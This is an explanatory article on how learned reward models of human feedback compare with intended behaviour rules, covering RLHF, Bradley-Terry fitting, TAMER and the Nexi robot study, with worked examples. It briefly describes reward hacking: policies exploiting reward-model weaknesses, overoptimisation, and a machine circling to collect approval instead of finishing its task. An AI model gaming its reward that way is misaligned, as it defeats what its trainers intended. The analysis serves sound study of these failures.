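# Learned models of human feedback: how well they match an intended behaviour rule and where they fail

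## What a reward model is and what it is compared with

A reward model is a function that predicts the feedback a person would give to an action in a given situation or an answer to a given prompt. Engineers fit it to a record of people's approvals, ratings or comparisons, and a machine then acts on its predictions without asking people each time. Robots and game characters have learned this way from a trainer with one button for approval and another for disapproval. Chatbots learn from people who read two answers and mark the better one, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons are practical because qualities such as politeness or harmlessness have no single correct answer for a chatbot to copy, and people often find it much easier to choose between two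 answers than to write an ideal one.

Whether the machine ends up behaving as its trainers wanted is a separate question. To answer it, we need to compare the reward model with the intended rule, also called a behaviour specification. This is a description of the behaviour the trainers want, complete enough to determine which action or answer is right in each case. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the rule might be "turn away from any drop deeper than two centimetres, otherwise go on".

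### From intention to action

The trainer starts with a rule in mind, watches the machine and gives feedback. A fitting procedure turns the feedback into a reward model. The simplest way for the machine to use the model is the greedy choice, which means computing the predicted reward of every available action and taking the highest. This works when there are few actions. A chatbot cannot score every possible answer, so developers either generate a handful and keep the one with the highest score, or train the chatbot until high-scoring answers become more probable. This training changes the chatbot's policy, which is its mapping from situations to actions. Liu and colleagues describe the usual safeguard, a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the starting model, because a policy that drifts too far may exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

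Information about the intended rule can be lost at every step, and feedback is already an imperfect copy of it. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues had 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum train a character in a version of the Super Mario game, and discarded the data of 63. Some of the 63 had misunderstood the instructions, and others had got stuck and rapidly alternated between pressing approval and disapproval. Even competent trainers need a moment to judge, so they press the button after the action it concerns. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal found that the trainer and the robot, Nexi, sometimes had different information about where an object was, so a sensible judgement could attach to the wrong situation.

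The fitted model loses more information, because the feedback covers only some cases and the model has to estimate the rest. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a public chatbot ranking that used more than 1.7 million comparisons to rank 130 models. In a typical data set for a reward model, each answer appears in only one comparison. That is too little to determine the answer's score, so the model infers it from other answers with similar features.

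Acting on a reward model's predictions adds a further loss. A system that chooses options with high scores tends to pick ones the model overrates and miss good ones the model underrates. Errors that cancel out on average may therefore not cancel out in the actions the system takes.

### Fitting to numbers and fitting to comparisons

Where the feedback is numerical, the standard method is regression. Write h for the feedback to action a in situation s, and r(s, a) for the model's prediction. The fitting procedure looks for the function r that makes the sum of (r(s, a) − h)² over all recorded cases as small as possible. Li and colleagues used a framework of this kind called TAMER, which counts an approving press as +1 and a disapproving one as −1. To deal with the delay, TAMER divides each press among the machine's recent actions, and an action's share is the estimated probability that the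 trainer was responding to it. In its simplest form the model is a weighted sum of features of the situation and action, and every label nudges the weights:

new weight = old weight + α × (h − r(s, a)) × feature value

Here α is a small number that sets how fast the weights change. If the model predicted 0.2 and the label is +1, the error is 0.8; with α at 0.1, the weight of a feature with value 1 rises by 0.08. Over many labels, the prediction for a case settles near the average feedback, which is 0.8 for nine approvals and one disapproval. In the Mario study, the software stopped learning while the trainer pressed nothing, so silence counted neither for nor against an action.

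Comparisons carry no numbers, only a winner. The usual bridge from winners to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 and long used for ranking sports teams:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose answer A scores one point more than answer B. The model then predicts that a person would prefer A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a three-point lead gives about 0.95. The fitting procedure chooses the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If a person picks B, fitting to that record moves the two scores closer together.

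The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 1 and 0 make the same prediction as scores of 101 and 100, so the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt, and a score of 4 does not by itself mean that an answer is good. Sun and colleagues explain that the formula follows if every answer has one fixed true score, every annotator adds a personal bias, and the difference between two biases follows a particular bell-shaped distribution. If this is why people disagree, the choices of the 27 people who preferred B show how close the two answers are. But if those people belong to a group that wants something different, or if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that the best-fitting scores then depend on which answers the developers sampled, so the same people with the same tastes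 could yield a different reward model.

Developers who hold numerical ratings can still fit a reward model to the differences between them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, compared ordinary regression with regression that minimises the square of (r(A) − r(B)) − (h(A) − h(B)), summed over pairs of answers to the same prompt. If all ratings for one prompt run two points high because the rater liked the topic, ordinary regression has to account for those two points, whereas subtraction removes them. Removing them doesn't affect the choice of action, since raising every option by the same amount leaves the best one unchanged.

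Neither method is always better. Lee and colleagues compared them by regret, which is how much worse the chosen behaviour is than the best available under the intended rule. In their simulations without any such shift, ordinary regression had lower regret because the data held few side-by-side comparisons of actions that differed in value. In a test on answers from a small language model, fitting differences did better once each training prompt had at least 64 scored answers. With 512 answers, it cut regret by 9.7% to 24%, depending on which existing reward model had supplied the scores. People rarely rate 64 answers to one question, so the finding applies mainly to data labelled by machines.

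### Right values, right order, right choice

"The reward model matches the rule" can mean that the model predicts the right values, ranks the options correctly, or leads to the right action. These meanings are not equivalent, even when there are only two actions. In the earlier vacuum cleaner example, the intended values are the average feedback of a trainer who applies the two-centimetre rule faithfully. The numbers are invented.

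| Situation | Intended: turn / go on | Predicted: turn / go on | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop of 20 cm | 1.00 / −1.00 | 9.00 / 4.00 | Turn (right) |
| Drop of 2.1 cm | 0.52 / 0.48 | 0.49 / 0.51 | Go on (wrong) |

The machine acts correctly at the deep drop even though its predictions there are off by 8 and 5 points, far beyond the scale of the feedback, but it goes over the edge at the shallow drop, where they are off by only 0.03. The effect of an error depends on its size relative to the gap between the actions. An error can change the greedy choice only where that gap is at most twice the error, a bound that *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) applies to scores in general.

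*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014), a work on reinforcement learning, points out that the smaller the gap in value between two actions, the more likely a mix-up is, but the less harm it does. This is somewhat reassuring, but only if the feedback reflects the real stakes. A robot vacuum that drops off a step it cannot climb is stuck for the day, even if its trainer would have disapproved only mildly.

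With more than two options, a model's accuracy at ranking also does not determine whether it picks the best one. Reward models for chatbots are commonly tested on accuracy, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines as the share of pairs of answers that the model puts in the right order. Ten answers make 45 pairs. A model that swaps only the best two gets 44 pairs right, an accuracy of 98%, but gives its highest score to the wrong answer. A model that puts the best answer first and reverses the other nine gets only 9 pairs right, or 20%, but still picks the best answer. More accurate scores do help with ranking. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) includes a proof that a smaller squared error in the scores gives a lower upper bound on the expected error in pairwise preferences. Because that bound is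 on an average, it does not guarantee that the model puts the top two answers in the right order.

Sun and colleagues stress that a perfect ranking is enough for picking the best available option, so the scores can be changed in any way that keeps their order. Training a policy also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues proved, for a simplified kind of policy, that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve behaviour arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the chatbot is likely to produce. A far less accurate model with more widely spread scores can improve behaviour faster. Their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters were consistent with this.

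That result helps to explain why reward models of similar accuracy led to quite different results in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers built ten reward models from one data set by flipping different shares of the labels, and treated each in turn as the true standard. They optimised policies against one score, the proxy reward, and checked the results against a more trusted score, the reference reward. More accurate proxies tended to produce better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for picking the best of several answers and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. One way a policy can go wrong is overoptimisation, in which continued training raises the proxy reward while the reference reward falls.

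### Noise, coverage, edges and jaggedness

We can picture a reward model as a set of reward maps, each showing the model's predictions for one action across all situations. The map for the vacuum cleaner's "go on" action would be a strip showing the predicted reward at every depth of drop. Four terms describe what can be wrong with such a map or with the feedback used to train the model.

Label noise is feedback that differs from what the intended rule would give because of error, delay, disagreement or misunderstanding. A diner who gives an excellent meal one star because they think one star means first place produces a noisy label. A few such mistakes have little effect on the average of many reviews, but if the form is so confusing that most people misread it, collecting more reviews will not help.

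Coverage is how much of the range of situations and actions has received feedback. A learner driver who has had lessons only in dry summer weather has no coverage of icy roads. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) reports that when machines estimate values from their own experience, their estimates for rarely visited situations can be essentially arbitrary, and greedy choice frequently depends on those estimates. The same reasoning applies to human feedback. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model's extrapolation beyond the labelled data as "learned rather than observed".

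The edge region consists of situations near the boundary between two prescribed actions, or at the limit of what has received feedback. At an amber light, for example, a driver should brake at one distance but drive on if a few metres closer. Two sensible instructors may well disagree there, so noise in the feedback is likely to be worst where the two actions are closest in merit.

Jaggedness means large changes in predicted reward between cases that the intended rule treats alike. An examiner marks jaggedly if they give an essay 80 marks and the same essay 55 in another typeface. A sharp change in predicted reward is correct where the rule itself changes sharply. The vacuum cleaner's rule, for example, changes abruptly at two centimetres, so a reward map that smoothed over that step would be less accurate.

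### When the intended rule is known

All of these terms refer to the intended rule, and a researcher can measure them only where someone has written it down. Experimenters can often do this because they choose the rule before training begins. Knox and colleagues, for instance, could draw each of Nexi's target behaviours as a diagram with the right action marked in each region of space. In work on language models, the usual substitute is a second reward model that stands in for human judgement, as in the study by Wen and colleagues. Researchers then know the standard exactly, but the setup is less realistic, because all ten of the models in that study started from the same language model and differed by random flips of labels, whereas people's mistakes often follow a pattern.

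Outside the laboratory, the intended rule is rarely available in full. Li and colleagues write that in their kind of training the reward function "is in the human teacher's mind". They measured success by the game's own score, but a visitor acting as the teacher may have been rewarding something else. For chatbots, Razin and colleagues note that developers use human preferences because the traits they want are hard to specify, and that the method assumes an unknown true reward behind those preferences. When many raters disagree, there may not be a single such reward.

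Developers tend to check a reward model against human labels that were not used to train it, but those labels also contain errors. If one comparison in ten is mislabelled, a model that followed the intended rule perfectly would score 90%, and one that had also learned the raters' habitual mistakes could score higher.

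## A robot trained by approval and disapproval

In 2013 Knox and colleagues reported that Nexi, a humanoid robot on wheels at the MIT Media Lab, had learned five ways of moving around a room from a person with two buttons, one worth +1 and the other −1. Nexi used the same software for all five behaviours, so training differed only in the feedback and in how the trainer moved an object that the robot tracked. For each behaviour the researchers drew the intended rule as a diagram and printed the reward maps that training had produced, so readers can compare the two.

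### From a press to an action

The method was TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which the Super Mario study also used. Its three modules are credit assignment, supervised learning and action selection.

Credit assignment means working out which action a press was about. Knox and colleagues assumed that a trainer responds 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the behaviour, with every delay in that range equally likely. If Nexi stops moving forward and begins to turn, and the trainer presses approval half a second later, the window from 0.8 to 0.2 seconds before the press covers 0.3 seconds of each action. Each action therefore gets half the credit. Credits from several presses add up, so an action's label can be well above 1.

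Supervised learning then fits a reward model to the labelled cases, by whatever regression method the designer chooses.

Nexi chose the action with the highest predicted reward and ignored any approval it might earn later. The trainer is supposed to supply the foresight. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argue that an attentive trainer already considers where an action will lead, so their feedback is a complete judgement of that action. They add that the machine doesn't need to experiment at random, because the trainer can disapprove of an unwanted action until its predicted reward falls below that of another. This second argument fails if the trainer doesn't know about a better action or can't judge its value.

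A robot that counts only immediate approval makes more work for the trainer, who has to "micromanage" it, as Knox, Stone and Breazeal put it in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* (2013). A trainer who wants the robot to reach a door has to teach the right action at each point on the way, because approving only when it arrives is not enough. Counting future approval would reduce this work, but it can also keep the robot from finishing the task. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), Knox and Stone found that trainers tend to give more approval than disapproval. In a task that ends at a goal, a machine that counts future approval may then collect more approval by going round in circles than by finishing. Counting future approval worked much better in tasks that had no end point.

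### Nexi's reward model

Nexi's software represented each situation by the distance to the object in metres and the angle to it in radians. The robot could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. Turns lasted 2.5 seconds and the other actions 1.5 seconds. At the set speeds, one forward action moved the robot about 11 centimetres and one turn rotated it about 21 degrees. It moved or turned less just after a change of action because it needed time to accelerate.

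The reward model was a k-nearest-neighbour model. To predict the reward for turning left, for example, it found the k recorded left turns in which the object's distance and angle were closest to the current ones, and averaged their labels. Each action had its own model, so approval of a left turn did not affect the prediction for a right turn. The software set k to the square root of the number of cases for that action, rounded down, so ten cases gave a k of 3.

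To measure similarity, the software rescaled distance and angle to run from 0 to 1 between the smallest and largest values in the training cases, and took the straight-line distance d between the two points. Before averaging, it multiplied each neighbour's label by the larger of these two factors:

1 − d/2 and 1/(1 + 5d)

A label from an identical situation therefore counted in full, while labels from less similar situations shrank towards zero. The shrinking was mild, since a label kept 29% of its value even at the largest d possible within the range of the recorded cases, about 1.41. An action with no recorded cases had a predicted reward of zero.

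When several actions had the same predicted reward, Nexi repeated its last action. At the start of training, all four actions had predicted rewards of zero, so Nexi picked one at random and repeated it until the trainer responded.

Knox and colleagues say that two of these choices were meant to limit feedback errors. Letting k grow reduced the influence of any single case, so one mistaken press would be less likely to cause erratic behaviour. Repeating the last action in a tie meant fewer changes of action early on, and so fewer presses that could belong to either of two actions. Shrinking labels with distance was meant to stop a few strongly negative labels early in training from making the robot avoid an action everywhere. It limited how far any negative label spread, whether or not the label was a mistake. They don't say that using a separate model for each action was meant to limit feedback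 errors, though it does confine a mistake to the action that received it.

### Five rules and their reward maps

Each intended rule was simple enough to state in a line or two. Active time is the time the robot spent learning, and session time also includes pauses.

| Behaviour | Intended rule | Active time (minutes) | Session time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Turn to face the object, move forward, stop just short of it | 27.3 | 38.5 |
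| Keep conversational distance | Go to the object and stop about 60 cm away | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away | Turn until facing the opposite direction; never move forward | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the object is near the front, otherwise turn from side to side; never move forward | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Magnetic control | Move forward if the object is near the centre of the back; turn right if it is behind the left shoulder and left if it is behind the right; otherwise stay still | 7.3 | 16.4 |

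The diagrams show the right action in each region with an arrow, or no arrow for "stay". They must specify some details that the verbal descriptions leave open, such as which way Nexi should turn at a given moment of a toy tantrum.

The reward maps are harder to read because each behaviour has four, one per action. Each is a heat map of the floor seen from above, with Nexi facing the top of the page. The colour at a spot shows the predicted reward for taking that action when the object is there. To predict what Nexi would do, a reader has to compare the same spot on all four maps and find the highest value. The maps for "look away" match the diagram if "stay" is highest when the object is behind the robot and a turn is highest everywhere else.

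The colours make it hard to compare actions with similar predicted rewards, where a small error can change which action the robot chooses. The colour scale for "go to" stops at 3 and −3, and the other four stop at 5 and −5, so two actions with predicted rewards of 6 and 9 would look the same.

Knox and colleagues point out one match. A small triangle marks the object's position at the end of training and testing, and in every case it lies where the rule prescribes staying still. This is encouraging, but it checks only one position per behaviour, and one where a well-trained robot would spend much of its time. For the rest of the floor, they don't report the share of positions at which the action with the highest of the four values matches the one in the diagram. They also print maps only for successful sessions, so readers can't compare these with maps from failed ones.

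Any judgement that the edges in these maps look ragged also comes from looking at the figure, not from a measurement. Ragged edges would not necessarily show that the trainer was inconsistent, because the nearest-neighbour method can also produce them. As the object moves, one recorded case drops out of the nearest k and another replaces it, so the prediction can change abruptly even if every press was correct. Uneven coverage has a similar effect, because cases accumulate wherever the object happens to be during training and the model fills in the rest of the floor from more distant cases.

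The way the angle was measured may have caused a further problem. If the software measured it from −180 to 180 degrees, an object just to the left of directly behind Nexi and one just to the right would have been at opposite ends of the scale, even though they were centimetres apart. "Look away" and "magnetic control" both depend on what happens directly behind the robot. Knox and colleagues don't specify the range of the angle or describe any correction for this.

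### Why "go to" took so much longer

The three- to sixfold difference in the table between "go to" and the other behaviours reflects more than how hard each was to learn. The trainer taught "go to" first. By the time he taught the other four, he had another half day of practice and a training strategy that seemed to work better, and the researchers had added an alarm that prevented a common error. The rules also differ in difficulty, since two of them never require the robot to move forward.

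The times also cover only successful sessions. The University of Texas at Austin's *Videos of Nexi being trained with TAMER* lists eight sessions in chronological order: a success with "go to", three failures with "magnetic control", then four successes. The 7.3 minutes for "magnetic control" is the active time of the fourth listed attempt at that behaviour.

Even so, a simple rule needed little feedback once the equipment worked. At 1.5 to 2.5 seconds per action, the 4.7 minutes for "toy tantrum" was enough for about 110 to 190 actions.

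### Judging a different situation from the one the robot recorded

Knox and colleagues attribute nearly all of the failed sessions to mismatches between what the trainer thought was happening and what the software recorded. Most often, the software had lost track of the object. Infrared cameras located both the robot and the object, but only the robot had a backup, which estimated its position from its wheels. When the object left the cameras' range, the software kept using its last known position. The trainer, unaware of this, kept judging the robot by where the object really was. If he moved the object from Nexi's left to its right, he might approve of a right turn, and the software would record that turning right was correct with the object on the left. The researchers fixed this with an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object.

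The other main cause was timing. The software counted each action from the moment of the command, but Nexi took a moment to move visibly in the new way. If a trainer disapproved of the robot still rolling forward after it had been commanded to turn, the software could attribute that disapproval to the turn. The researchers chose the 1.5- and 2.5-second durations so that each action would be visible for long enough to judge.

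In both cases the trainer responded sensibly to what they saw. These errors are also harder to average away than an occasional accidental press. While the object is out of range, every press may be recorded at the same wrong position, so most of the k neighbours there can be wrong at once.

The remedy is to show the trainer what the software senses. Knox and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Crick and others in which people steered a robot. Those who saw only what the robot could sense did the task worse than those with a full video feed, but the robot learned better from their examples. Knox and Stone similarly advise in *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that feedback is better if the machine can show its action or intention.

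They had begun to try this on Nexi a year before the case study. In *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (2012), Knox, Stone and Breazeal describe a prototype in which the robot named its next action aloud while still carrying out the current one. Two extra buttons let the trainer approve or disapprove of the planned action, and the software added these labels to the same training data. A robot could then learn to avoid a harmful action without taking it. The 2012 paper does not compare training with and without the extra buttons, so how much they help remained unknown.

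### One trainer and two numbers

Knox was the only trainer in the 2013 case study. He was its first author and had developed TAMER with Stone. He knew how the software would use each press and could adjust his feedback accordingly. MIT Media Lab's *Training a Robot using Positive and Negative Reinforcement* presents the system as a way for ordinary, non-technical users to train a robot, but no such users trained the robot in the study. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for work with many trainers and other tasks.

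Describing the situation with only two numbers also made it unusually easy to cover the range of possible situations. If each number is divided into ten bands, there are 100 combinations, which a few hundred actions can sample reasonably well. With six numbers there would be a million. External cameras supplied the object's position, so the robot didn't have to recognise anything. In the 2012 trials, the real robot had learned only behaviours that depended on a single number, either the angle to the trainer or the distance. Following and avoiding a person, which need both, had worked only in simulation. The case study was therefore an advance on those trials, but it is weak evidence about robots that have to interpret camera images themselves.

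TAMER had already worked in computer games with other trainers. For *TAMER* (2008), Knox and Stone had nine people, four of whom had no background in computer science, train a program to play Tetris. The reward model was a weighted sum of 22 measurements of the board, such as the height of each column and the number of holes. By the third game, the programs averaged about 66 lines cleared per game. One program that learned without a human trainer cleared 5 lines at that stage and took 120 games to reach 50.

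However, the human-trained programs stopped improving early, and most trainers had given up by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the program further. A program that used a genetic algorithm cleared 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games of training. Knox and Stone suspected that their fixed step size, the α in the weight-update formula, limited improvement. They also suggested that a weighted sum of these 22 measurements might be able to describe an excellent way of playing but not a trainer's feedback. If so, learning from feedback would be harder than the task itself required.

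Their 2009 experiments added Mountain Car, a game in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out. Nineteen people trained it. On average, their cars compared well with two programs that learned from the game's own score, but results varied widely between trainers. Cars trained by the best five people consistently beat both programs, while cars trained by the worst five did somewhat worse than the stronger program. The Nexi study used only one trainer, an expert, so its result cannot show how well an ordinary user would do.

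As in the Mario study, the game scores are weak evidence of whether the reward model reproduced what the trainer wanted. Knox and Stone wrote that measuring directly against the trainer's own reward function was "impractical to impossible". The same move could also get different feedback depending on how the program was currently playing, because the instructions suggested that trainers hold back approval until they saw a desired move and then reward it heavily.

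### Deep TAMER

A weighted sum or a nearest-neighbour lookup works when someone has already reduced the situation to a few useful numbers. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) instead used a deep neural network that took in the last two frames of the Atari game Bowling, or 51,200 pixel values. Fifteen minutes of feedback cannot teach a network to interpret that many numbers, so the researchers first trained part of it, without human feedback, to compress the frames to 100 numbers and reconstruct them. The trainers' feedback then had to train only the smaller remaining part. The software also stored every press, typically about 1,000 in a session, and learned from each one repeatedly.

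Nine people each trained a program to play Bowling this way for 15 minutes. On average, the programs passed their trainers' own scores after 7 minutes and an expert human's score after 15. Six of the nine programs ended up bowling better than their trainers. Another nine people used the original TAMER with a linear model on the same images, and their programs learned nothing useful in the same time. Warnell and colleagues attribute this to the linear model, which is plausible, but Deep TAMER also changed how the software learned from each press, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the network.

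Trainers tended to wait until the pins had fallen, two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered, so Warnell and colleagues widened the credit-assignment window to between 0.2 and 4 seconds before the feedback. Players trained with this window did better than players trained with one that favoured quick responses. But at 20 frames a second, the wide window attaches the same label to about 76 frames, most of which have nothing to do with the decision the trainer was judging. This adds a lot of label noise in exchange for a better chance of including the right moment. It worked in Bowling, the only game they tested, and they tried few other settings because human feedback was so hard to collect.

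### Robot training in 2025 and 2026

TAMER is still used for tasks with few choices. In *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025), children taught a robot by marking each of its answers as correct (+1) or incorrect (−1). The right answer in a lesson does not depend on the child's opinion, so mistaken labels are much easier to identify than they were with Nexi.

GUIDE fits a reward model to a trainer's live ratings and uses the model's predictions to continue training the machine after the trainer leaves. Its successor, *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), converts ratings given within a short time of each other into comparisons. A trainer's standards can shift during a session, but a comparison between two moments a few seconds apart should remain valid.

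A reward function written in advance can partly make up for scarce feedback. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a test in which five volunteers made 400 comparisons between animations of a robot opening a window. A system that started from a rough hand-written reward learned faster and succeeded more often than one that relied on the comparisons alone. Nexi had no hand-written reward to fall back on. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes TAMER and Deep TAMER as "reward replacement" because they use predicted approval as the only reward. Only further feedback can correct the predictions if they are wrong.

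In recent work on real robot arms, people often judge whether the whole task succeeded instead of rating each movement. The operators in *USER* (2026) gave a 1 for success and a 0 otherwise, and on a peg-insertion task, a learned reward model worked about as well as their labels. *BEE* (2026) compares several methods in which a person with a virtual-reality controller takes over when the robot needs correcting and signals when the task is complete. Taking over shows the robot what to do instead, whereas pressing Nexi's disapproval button showed only that something was wrong. Success labels spare the trainer from rating every movement, but the learning method then has to work out which movements led to success.

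*Position* (2026) measures how often a reward model and human judges disagree about which of two real robot runs was better, which is the kind of figure that the Nexi study lacks. Even a low rate would apply only to the runs that people had judged. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that a reward model that is accurate on existing records can become unreliable when training takes the robot into new situations.

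## A worked example of how gaps and mistakes change the chosen action

Nexi's printed reward maps don't show how any single press changed the robot's behaviour. To calculate this by hand, we use a smaller, invented example with Nexi's prediction formula.

Suppose a robot senses only its distance to an object. Call this x, which runs from 0 (touching the object) to 1 (the far side of the room). The robot can stay, go forward or turn. The intended rule is to stay when x is 0.3 or less and go forward beyond that. The trainer has given eight labels, all correct:

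| Action | Approved (+1) at x = | Disapproved (−1) at x = | Number of labels | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.1 | 5 | 2 |
| Stay | 0.2, 0.25 | 0.6 | 3 | 1 |
| Turn | none | none | 0 | 0 |

As on Nexi, k is the square root of the number of labels for an action, rounded down, and the action's predicted reward at x is the average of its k nearest labels, each multiplied by 1 − d/2, where d is the label's distance from x. Turning has no labels, so its predicted reward is 0 everywhere. To keep the arithmetic simple, x is already on a scale from 0 to 1.

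At x = 0.45, for instance, the nearest forward labels are the approvals at 0.5 and 0.6, which count as 0.975 and 0.925 and average 0.95. The nearest label for staying is the disapproval at 0.6, which counts as −0.925. The robot therefore goes forward, as it should.

### Correct labels and a misplaced boundary

Between x = 0.35 and x = 0.5, the same two approvals determine the prediction for going forward:

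forward = ½ × [(1 − (0.5 − x)/2) + (1 − (0.6 − x)/2)] = 0.725 + 0.5x

For staying, the nearest label between 0.25 and 0.425 is the approval at 0.25:

stay = 1 − (x − 0.25)/2 = 1.125 − 0.5x

Both predictions are 0.925 at x = 0.40. Closer to the object, staying has the higher predicted reward, so the robot wrongly stays between 0.30 and 0.40. If x = 1 stood for two metres, a robot approaching from across the room would stop 20 centimetres too early.

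The trainer made no mistake. The boundary falls at 0.40 because that is halfway between the approval for staying, at 0.25, and the average position of the two forward approvals, 0.55. There are no labels between 0.25 and 0.5, so the software cannot learn from the data that the rule changes at 0.3.

The reward map for going forward is also jagged. The predicted reward is 0.9 just above x = 0.35 but drops to 0.025 just below it, where the disapproval at 0.1 replaces the approval at 0.6 as the second-nearest label. The intended rule treats both positions alike. The drop doesn't change the chosen action here, because staying has a predicted reward of 0.95 at that point, which is higher than both values for going forward.

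### One mistaken press and an untried action

Now suppose that the trainer pressed the wrong button at x = 0.7, so the label there is −1. Between 0.6 and 0.7, the nearest forward labels are the approval at 0.6 and the mistaken disapproval:

forward = ½ × [(1 − (x − 0.6)/2) − (1 − (0.7 − x)/2)] = 0.325 − 0.5x

This falls to zero at x = 0.65 and reaches its lowest value, −0.025, at x = 0.7. The approval at 0.8 then raises it, and it crosses zero again at x = 0.75.

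| x | Forward before the mistake | Forward after it | Stay | Turn | Choice after the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.975 | 0.975 | −0.975 | 0 | Forward |
| 0.62 | 0.975 | 0.015 | −0.990 | 0 | Forward |
| 0.70 | 0.975 | −0.025 | −0.950 | 0 | Turn |
| 0.90 | 0.925 | 0.025 | −0.850 | 0 | Forward |

The robot turns between 0.65 and 0.75, although nobody approved of turning. If it could only stay or go forward, the wrong label would not have changed its behaviour, since −0.025 is still far above −0.95. The error requires both the wrong label and an untried action with a predicted reward of zero.

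The stretch covers only a tenth of the range, but a robot approaching from beyond it could not step over it. On the two-metre scale, the stretch is 20 centimetres wide, and one of Nexi's forward steps covered about 11 centimetres. Once inside the stretch, the robot would keep turning on the spot until the trainer intervened, because turning doesn't change its distance to the object.

The starting value of zero was useful to Knox and colleagues because it let them make Nexi try something else by disapproving, since an action with a negative prediction loses to one that has no labels. Other starting values cause other problems. If untried actions started at +1, the robot in the example would try turning almost everywhere, because distance has reduced nearly every other prediction below 1. If they started at −1, it would keep going forward at 0.7, but early in training it could get stuck repeating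 an action that the trainer had already disapproved of.

One disapproval for turning at x = 0.5 removes the unwanted stretch. The predicted reward for turning at x = 0.7 is then −0.9, so the robot goes forward there again. The mistaken label remains, however, and the predicted reward for going forward at x = 0.7 is still −0.025 when it should be close to 1.

The only label for turning also sets that action's prediction over the whole range, and the prediction is still −0.75 at x = 1. This is harmless under the present rule. But if the rule required a turn near the far wall, the trainer would first have to disapprove of the other actions there until their predictions fell below −0.75.

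### Where a label goes matters more than how many there are

Correcting the mistake at 0.7 leaves the boundary misplaced. The table shows how the boundary changes when the trainer adds different sets of correct labels to the original eight.

| Labels added | Number added | Learned boundary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.40 |
| Approve forward at 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85 | 4 | 0.40 |
| Approve forward at 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 | 4 | 0.425 |
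| Approve forward at 0.35 | 1 | 0.3375 |
| Disapprove of staying at 0.35 | 1 | 0.30 |

Adding four approvals among the existing ones doesn't move the boundary. Adding four at the far end makes it slightly worse, because k rises from 2 to 3 with nine forward labels. The third neighbour is then the approval at 0.7, which lowers the prediction for going forward near the boundary.

A single approval for going forward at x = 0.35 does much better. The prediction for going forward between 0.30 and 0.35 becomes 0.7875 + 0.5x. At x = 0.3375, this equals the prediction for staying, so the robot is now wrong over less than 4% of the range.

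However, the robot stays when the object is at 0.35, so the trainer has no forward movement there to approve. The trainer can instead put the object at that distance and disapprove when the robot stays. In this example that label works even better, since it moves the boundary to exactly 0.30, though this is partly luck because the labels on either side happen to be the same distance from 0.3. If the trainer then also approves of the forward movement at 0.35, the boundary overshoots to 0.275, and the robot starts going forward when it is slightly too close to the object.

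Choosing examples carefully can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, compared three ways of teaching a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001, with no mistakes in the labels. A learner given random examples would need about 1,000. A learner that chose each question to halve the remaining interval would need about 10. A teacher who already knew the threshold would need only two examples, one just below it and one just above. For a threshold of 0.3, they suggest examples at 0.29 and 0.31.

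Nexi's formula gives the same result. If the only labels were an approval for staying at 0.29 and one for going forward at 0.31, the boundary would be at 0.30 and the robot would follow the rule everywhere. But outside that gap, the two predictions would differ by only 0.01. If the trainer pressed the wrong button for the forward label, the robot would stay at every distance.

*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) similarly warns that when learners choose their own questions, very large reductions in the number of questions usually appear only for relatively simple rules and favourable kinds of noise.

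A teacher also has to know what the learner has already learned. The trainer in the example would have little reason to test x = 0.35 without noticing that the robot stopped too early. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, studied this problem in a system that learns a reward from comparisons. In simulation, a teacher who knew both the target and the learner's current beliefs needed about half as many rounds as a learner choosing its own questions. Four teachers who took turns without seeing each other's lessons lost part of that advantage, because they used some rounds to teach things the learner already knew. The researchers then had the learner show the teacher a comparison that corrected the teacher's beliefs about what the learner had learned. In an experiment with 101 people, each alternating with a simulated second teacher,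 teaching with these comparisons brought the learned reward closer to the true one than teaching without them.

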